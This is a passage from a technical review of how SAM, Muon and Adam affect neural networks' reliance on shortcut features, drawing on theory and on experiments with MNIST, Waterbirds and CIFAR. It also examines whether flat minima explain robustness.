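If the loss goes to zero and the coefficients settle into a fixed direction, a two-layer network trained with standard SAM reaches the same solution as one trained with gradient descent. That solution has the smallest sum of absolute coefficients for a given margin, and on the single example it uses only the major feature. The radius ρ stays fixed while the weights keep growing, so SAM's uphill move has less and less effect.

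If the major feature is a shortcut, SAM only postpones reliance on it, which is the reverse of unlearning. A network may rely on the shortcut less if training stops early, but it loses this benefit if training continues for long enough. Ordinary training may well stop long before the limit, though, as Hill and colleagues found for retrained last layers. The loss curve could help show when the change happens, because in Moon and colleagues' simulations the loss under SAM stayed nearly flat while the minor features grew, then dropped quickly once the major ones took over.

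The model also predicts that switching to SAM late, when the weights are already large, does little to change which features a network uses. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, late SAM lowered sharpness and test error, which fits the suspicion that SAM's early and late effects are separate.

SAM's preference for minor features can become permanent if it perturbs every weight by exactly ρ, instead of limiting the length of the whole perturbation as standard SAM does. At depth 2, features whose weights start below ρ shrink to zero, and the network ends up relying on the strongest remaining feature. That will be a minor feature if the major feature starts below ρ and at least one minor feature starts above it.

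At depth L, the winner is the feature with the largest value of

$$\mu_j\,(w_{0,j}-\rho)^{L-2}$$

among those whose starting weight w₀,ⱼ is above ρ. Suppose a three-layer network has features of 1 and 2, with starting weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Under gradient descent (ρ = 0) the scores are 0.5 and 0.6, and the major feature wins. With ρ = 0.2 they are 0.3 and 0.2, and the minor one wins. The choice depends on the random start rather than on which feature is more useful, and standard SAM, the usual version in practice, doesn't work this way.

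Moon and colleagues observed similar behaviour on datasets with several examples, in deeper diagonal networks and in small convolutional networks. On MNIST, they used Grad-CAM, which maps the image regions that influence a prediction. The maps emphasized faint and background pixels more for networks trained with SAM, and the digit more for networks trained with gradient descent. This matches the theory, but it also shows that a minor feature can be irrelevant. The core feature in an image of a digit is its shape, so more emphasis on the background is not obviously an improvement. Like the theory of Pesme and colleagues, this theory applies mainly to shortcuts that are easy to learn because their input values are large.

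### Fewer directions in the representation

More even learning might seem to conflict with the low-rank features that Andriushchenko and colleagues found under SAM. They define rank as the number of principal components that explain 99% of the variation in a layer's output. It fell in image classifiers trained on four standard datasets and in networks trained to match photographs with captions. These are the ranks for two publicly available ImageNet models, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and an MLP-Mixer (Mixer-B/16):

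| Position in the network | ViT, standard | ViT, SAM | Mixer, standard | Mixer, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 412 | 346 | 425 | 369 |
| Three-quarters | 467 | 426 | 301 | 477 |
| Last block | 680 | 617 | 695 | 620 |

The increase in the Mixer at three-quarters depth is the only exception among the models they compared in this way.

A small experiment shows one way the reduction happens. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained a network with 100 ReLU neurons to imitate a network with three. SAM lowered the rank from 19 to 4, and with the largest radius only 10 of the 100 neurons ever responded to a training example. The weights became larger, so SAM wasn't acting like weight decay. They also derived the cause for squared loss. To a first approximation, each SAM step on an example x includes a part that lowers the input to every active neuron j by

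$$\eta\rho\,\frac{\sqrt{\ell}}{\|\nabla f\|}\,(w_j\cdot x)\,\|x\|^2$$

where ℓ is the loss on the example. A neuron switches off unless fitting the data pushes it back up strongly enough.

Under this formula, SAM does not protect hard features. Every neuron active on a given example loses the same fraction of its input, so a neuron that learns slowly is more likely to switch off than one that learns quickly. In the diagonal network, by contrast, SAM holds back strong features more than weak ones. The two models therefore differ in which features SAM impairs more, and neither includes a shortcut that competes with a core feature in a deep network.

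The features SAM learns can still be both low-rank and balanced if the directions it removes don't include the hard feature's. Nguyen and colleagues report a similar combination in one paper. SAM learned features more evenly in their toy experiments, and the networks they trained with it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had a smaller sum of absolute weights than those trained with SGD, which they take as a sign of a sparser solution.

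But low rank doesn't seem to be why SAM improves accuracy. Andriushchenko and colleagues forced a low rank on the caption-matching networks by adding a narrow linear layer. The image retrieval error fell from 23.3% to 22.7%, but the text retrieval error rose from 22.2% to 22.9%. SAM lowered the image error by 4.7 points and the text error by 3.0 points. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that the low rank is a useful side effect of SAM.

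The radius ρ may determine whether SAM removes only directions that the network doesn't need. In their image classifiers, the rank kept falling as ρ increased, but test error fell at first and then rose. At a large radius, SAM may be removing directions that the network needs, and these could plausibly include slowly learned features. Measuring both rank and probing error on the stacked images, over a range of ρ, would show whether the core feature is lost.

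## Whether more even learning means less reliance on the shortcut

Nguyen and colleagues proved that SAM learns an easy and a hard feature more evenly early in training, and Springer and colleagues found that it encodes hard features better. Neither result shows that the network then relies less on the easy feature. Researchers have tested whether more even learning reduces this reliance more directly with Muon and Adam, two other optimizers that learn features more evenly than SGD, by measuring how closely the trained networks follow a shortcut. These experiments test only that link and aren't evidence about gradient noise, large learning rates or SAM, which change training in other ways.

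### Muon and a single bright pixel

Muon is a recent optimizer known for fast training, and DeepSeek used it for its V4 language model. It works on the gradient of a whole weight matrix at once. Any matrix is a sum of separate patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon keeps the patterns but makes all the strengths equal:

$$G = U S V^\top, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, U V^\top$$

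Here G is the gradient with momentum, U and V hold the patterns, and S holds their strengths. A weak pattern in the gradient therefore moves the weights as far as a strong one.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, start from earlier theory about two-layer linear networks. From small initial weights, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first and the others later. A simplified Muon learns all of them at the same speed, so it finishes the weakest first. If a pattern has strength s in the data and the network has so far learned a strength of a, the two rules are

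$$\text{gradient descent: } \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a), \qquad \text{simplified Muon: } a = t^2 \text{ until } a = s$$

Suppose the core feature is a digit of strength 1, the shortcut is a pixel, and both start at a = 0.001. The table gives the pixel's share of the total learned strength when the stronger feature is half learned.

| Strength of the pixel | Pixel's share, gradient descent | Pixel's share, simplified Muon |
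|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 50% |
| 2 | 96% | 50% |

Even learning helps when the shortcut is the stronger feature and does harm when it is the weaker one.

To test this on a real network, Dragutinović and colleagues added one lit pixel to every MNIST training image, at a position that identified the digit. The pixel always matched the digit, so p = 0. They trained a small convolutional network for ten epochs, using the best learning rate they found for each optimizer. They then tested it on images without the pixel and on images with another digit's pixel. In the second test, the pixel and the digit's shape conflict, so the network's answers show which one it relies on more.

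The SGD network relied on the digit alone for much longer than the Muon network. At the end of training, on test images where the digit and the pixel conflicted, the SGD network followed the digit more often than the pixel, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. In a run of 100 epochs, the SGD network showed no sign that it would later switch to the pixel.

Dragutinović and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the last hidden layer, and these identified both the digit and the pixel perfectly throughout training under either optimizer. The classifiers' error rates therefore don't reveal that one network relied more on the digit and the other more on the pixel. The classifiers do show that accuracy on the conflicting images fell late in training because the pixel's influence grew, not because the network lost the digit. SGD delayed reliance on the pixel, much as the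 large learning rate delayed learning of the patch in Li and colleagues' experiments, but neither network unlearned the shortcut.

Dragutinović and colleagues varied the pixel's brightness and recorded the best accuracy each network reached on images without the pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright. The same crossover appeared when only 95% or 90% of the training images had a pixel, this time in accuracy on conflicting images.

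A faint pixel is hardly a shortcut in the usual sense, because SGD learns it more slowly than the digit. When the pixel was the easier feature, more even learning helped. The experiment therefore supports the premise for shortcuts that are easy to learn. But an irrelevant feature can also be hard to learn, as a hospital's faint mark on a medical scan might be, and an optimizer that speeds up the learning of all slow features will speed up that one too.

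The linear theory explains the order of learning but not why the trained networks ended up relying on different features. In the theory, both optimizers eventually learn each pattern at its full strength and reach the same solution. The best accuracy during training is also a generous measure, since someone who doesn't know about the pixel can't tell when to stop.

Learning evenly had another drawback in the same paper. In one task, a linear network translated between seven input formats and seven output formats, and the training data covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. When trained with SGD, the network learned the rule common to all of them and got the unseen combinations right. With simplified Muon, it fitted the training data just as well but memorized each combination separately. This could matter for shortcuts, because memorizing the conflicting examples lets a network keep using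 a shortcut that sometimes fails. Dragutinović and colleagues didn't test this link.

### Adam and a coloured patch

Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that, on a task with two informative inputs, gradient descent ends up using only the first, while a simplified Adam that keeps only the sign of each gradient uses both. The proof assumes unlimited data and a linear loss. In the paper's simulations of this task, Adam's advantage in test accuracy was always below one percentage point.

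Their experiment with a planted shortcut gave a much larger difference. One class consisted of zeros with a small red patch in the corner, and the other of ones and twos with a green patch. They trained a two-layer network until its loss reached 0.005 and then swapped the patch colours in the test images.

| Optimizer | Accuracy with swapped colours (%) | Agreement with a linear model (%) |
|---|---|---|
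| SGD | 66.6 | 95.5 |
| Adam | 86 | 84 |

A network that used only the patch would get every swapped image wrong, so both networks used the digits to some extent. But the three digits are about equally common in MNIST, so a classifier that always answered "one or two" would score about 67%. SGD's score therefore doesn't show that its network could recognize the digits when the patch was swapped. Accuracy for each class would show whether it could. The paper also doesn't report the spread between runs, although a gap of 19 points probably isn't chance.

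Vasudeva and colleagues use each network's agreement with a linear model to measure how simple its decision boundary is. This agreement doesn't measure reliance on the patch, because a linear model can also tell these digits apart fairly well. The figures in the table imply that the linear model scored about 70%. The Adam network was right in nearly all the cases where it disagreed with the linear model, and the SGD network did slightly worse than the linear model.

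Adam also did worse than SGD in the pixel experiment at the standard intensity. Vasudeva and colleagues don't claim that Adam is always better, and the two papers together suggest that the better optimizer depends on the shortcut.

A better test of the premise is their experiment on Shah and colleagues' stacked images, with the digit as the shortcut. They measured worst-group accuracy twice, once for the trained network and once after retraining its last layer on balanced data to see how well it encodes the photograph. These are averages over five seeds:

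| Conflict rate p | Network | As trained, SGD (%) | As trained, Adam (%) | Last layer retrained, SGD (%) | Last layer retrained, Adam (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | ResNet-18 | 0.8 | 14.2 | 71.0 | 84.7 |
| 0.05 | ResNet-34 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 59.3 | 82.7 |
| 0.01 | ResNet-18 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 60.4 | 71.4 |
| 0.01 | ResNet-34 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.6 | 69.1 |

At p = 0.01, Adam improved the encoding of the photograph, the core feature, by 11 and 22 points, but the trained networks made no more use of that feature and still got almost every image in their worst group wrong. At p = 0.05, the better encoding improved the predictions somewhat, but the networks still did far worse than guessing on their worst group. If SAM's better encoding works the same way, it may help little when conflicting examples are rare unless the last layer is retrained.

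The comparison probably favors Adam, because the SGD runs started at a learning rate of 0.001. That was the lowest value in Barsbey and colleagues' ResNet18 sweep on the ten-class version of these images, where larger values did much better. This choice may explain some of the difference between the optimizers, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the two measurements of each Adam network.

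On the standard benchmarks, Adam's advantage was clear only for text. The table gives worst-group accuracy with the spread over four runs.

| Dataset | SGD (%) | Adam (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 2.6 |
| CelebA | 67.6 ± 3.1 | 68.2 ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 2.2 |

Vasudeva and colleagues describe Adam's worst-group accuracy as significantly better, but on the two image datasets the differences are smaller than the spread. On each of these datasets, they used one setting for SGD, taken from earlier work, but tried four for Adam. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% on Waterbirds by tuning ordinary training, a much larger gain than Vasudeva and colleagues got by switching from SGD to Adam. On CivilComments, Adam also raised the average over all groups by 11 points, so SGD had learned the task less well overall.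 MultiNLI is the most convincing case, because Adam raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points and the average by less than 2.

In one experiment, Adam seemed to make a network drop a shortcut. Vasudeva and colleagues used the strings of Qiu and colleagues with p = 0.1, a shortcut of a single entry, and a core feature that depended on eight entries. They tracked how well a retrained last layer could compute each feature, as a correlation between 0 and 1. The network learned the shortcut early with both optimizers. With SGD the shortcut stayed, with a correlation of 0.81 at the end of training, while with Adam it faded as the network learned the core feature, and ended at 0.20.

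The fall is in the encoding of the shortcut itself, so a stronger core feature can't explain it. But the size of the effect depended on the initial weights. With PyTorch's standard initialization, the final values were 0.49 for SGD and 0.31 for Adam, with large spreads. The network was also only 20 neurons wide, so it may have had to reuse neurons that a wider network could have left unchanged. Qiu and colleagues found that the shortcut neurons in their 100-neuron network mostly survived at low p.

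Adam's final network was also unbalanced, encoding the core feature with a correlation of 0.95 and the shortcut with 0.20. Its better predictions came with a representation that favoured the core feature, which is different from learning all features at the same rate.

### SAM on data where the shortcut fails

There is less direct evidence on whether SAM reduces reliance on the shortcut. Nguyen and colleagues trained a ResNet18 from scratch on Waterbirds with p = 0.05 and tested it on balanced data. Across three runs, SAM improved performance by 6.21% compared with SGD, presumably in percentage points of accuracy. In most of their experiments, they fixed SAM's radius at 0.1 and used the same learning rate schedule for both optimizers, so SAM didn't benefit from a wider hyperparameter search. They leave a fuller study of distribution shift to later work.

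Balanced accuracy can rise without the network relying less on the background. If half the test images are conflicting, a gain of 6.2 points could come from 12.4 points on those images and none on the rest. It could also come from 6.2 points on both halves, because the network recognizes birds better but depends on the background as much as before. The second explanation is plausible because SAM usually improves ordinary accuracy too. Accuracy for each group would show which explanation is right, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report it. Published figures for worst-group accuracy under SAM, without group labels in training, seem hard to find.

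They also tried to get SAM's benefit by changing the data instead of the optimizer. Their method, called USEFUL, has three steps:

1. Train the network briefly, for 5 to 10% of the usual number of epochs.
2. Within each class, sort the training examples into two clusters by the network's output.
3. Duplicate the cluster with the higher average loss and train a new network from scratch on the enlarged dataset.

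The low-loss cluster should contain the examples with the fast feature, so duplicating the others should speed up learning of the slow feature. Nguyen and colleagues prove that for any early SAM step, strengthening the slow feature by the right amount makes ordinary gradient descent move in the same direction. In the earlier worked step, SAM lowered the ratio of fast to slow growth from 8 to 5.4. Gradient descent gives the same ratio if the slow feature is 14% stronger, because growth depends on the cube of the strength.

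Duplicating examples works a little differently, because it changes how often the fast feature appears but not the strength of the slow one. If nine in ten examples contain the fast feature and the method duplicates only the remaining tenth, that share drops to 82%. The fast feature then grows about 9% more slowly relative to the slow one.

On Waterbirds, SGD with this method improved balanced performance by 5.8%, nearly as much as SAM, but the two may work differently. A network that has just begun to rely on the background has high losses on conflicting images, so the method probably duplicates many of them. If it duplicated only the conflicting images, p would rise from 0.05 to 0.095, and by Qiu and colleagues' formula the best strength for a shortcut-only network would fall from 2.94 to 2.25. The method would then weaken the shortcut by adding evidence against it to the training data,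 which SAM leaves unchanged.

SAM and the upsampling method also lowered test error under another kind of distribution shift. In a version of CIFAR-10 where the largest class had ten times as many training images as the smallest, test error fell from 10.0% with SGD to 9.5% with the upsampling method, 8.9% with SAM and 8.2% with both. The spreads were about 0.2 points or less. Equalizing the class sizes lowered SGD's error only to 9.8%, so the upsampling method did more than correct the imbalance. Rare classes aren't shortcuts, though, so this result provides little evidence about reliance on an easy cue.

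*Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) compares eight versions of SAM on domains they were not trained on. This is a stricter test than the one Springer and colleagues used because it doesn't refit a classifier for the new domain. The researchers conclude that SAM can improve accuracy there and that the strongest variants improve it further. But less reliance on a shortcut is only one of many reasons a network can do better on a new domain.

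The most direct measurements are still the adaptive SAM sweeps by Barsbey and colleagues. SAM nearly matched a large learning rate on Colored MNIST but did much worse than one on MNIST-CIFAR. SAM's benefit appears to vary a lot with the shortcut, as Muon's did with the brightness of the pixel.

### Flat minima and robustness

If SAM does reduce reliance, the cause could be its updates during training or the flatness of the weights it ends with. The flatness explanation has a longer history. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) proposed looking for flat minima to improve performance on new domains, and the paper on eight versions of SAM derives a sharpness-dependent bound on error under distribution shift.

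Vasudeva and colleagues summarize *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) as finding that flatter minima can go with better accuracy on familiar data, but that under distribution shift flatness may be unrelated to accuracy or even go with worse accuracy. They also cite a finding that Adam ends in sharper minima than SGD. They didn't measure sharpness in their patch experiment, but if that finding held there, the network trained with Adam reached a sharper minimum and relied less on the shortcut.

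In large-scale experiments, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found that weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM often led to sharper minima, and that these could coincide with better accuracy, calibration and robustness. On synthetic data, sharpness rose as the decision boundary became tighter, even though the networks classified new examples perfectly. The paper concludes that sharpness depends on the function a network has to learn, so low sharpness isn't a sign of quality in itself. Robustness covers more than resistance to a planted shortcut, but the finding makes it harder to attribute SAM's benefits to flat minima.

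There are simple reasons to expect flatness to be uninformative about shortcuts. One is that sharpness is a property of the training loss. Take a classifier whose output is γ_s times a shortcut of ±1, at p = 0. With the logistic loss, the curvature in γ_s is

$$\phi(\gamma_s)\,\phi(-\gamma_s)$$

which is 0.105 at γ_s = 2 and 0.0025 at γ_s = 6. The classifier becomes about 40 times flatter as its dependence on the shortcut grows. Nothing in the training data conflicts with the shortcut, so the loss has no steep side to reveal the problem.

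The other reason is that two sets of weights can compute the same function but differ greatly in sharpness. In the two-weight network of Zhou and colleagues, SAM found a flatter minimum without changing any predictions.

Nguyen and colleagues provide a useful comparison, because their upsampling method changes the final flatness without using SAM's updates. These are results for a ResNet18 on ordinary CIFAR-10:

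| Training | Test error (%) | Largest curvature | Largest curvature divided by fifth largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 5.07 | 53.8 | 3.8 |
| SGD with upsampling | 4.79 | 41.8 | 1.5 |
| SAM | 4.23 | 12.4 | 2.4 |

Which method finds the flattest minimum depends on the measure. SAM has the lowest maximum curvature, but upsampling has the lowest ratio of largest to fifth-largest curvature, which Nguyen and colleagues also treat as a measure of sharpness. Dividing the maximum curvature by this ratio suggests that the fifth-largest curvature was about 14 under SGD, 28 with upsampling and 5 under SAM. Upsampling seems to have lowered the ratio partly by increasing the curvature in other directions, which few people would call flattening the minimum.

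On CIFAR-10, flatness, as measured by maximum curvature, and accuracy do increase together. Upsampling achieved 29% of SAM's reduction in curvature and 33% of its reduction in test error. On Waterbirds, upsampling achieved 93% of SAM's gain on balanced data. If the curvatures there were similar to those on CIFAR-10, most of that gain didn't depend on reaching a minimum as flat as SAM's. This is a guess, because Nguyen and colleagues report curvature only for CIFAR-10.

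The test of late SAM on Colored MNIST proposed earlier could show whether SAM's updates or the flatness of the final weights matters, if researchers also trained a network with SAM only at the start and measured the curvature of every network. If the updates matter, the network that used SAM only at the start should rely less on colour than the SGD network, even if its weights end up just as sharp. If final flatness matters, the network that used SAM only at the end should do better.
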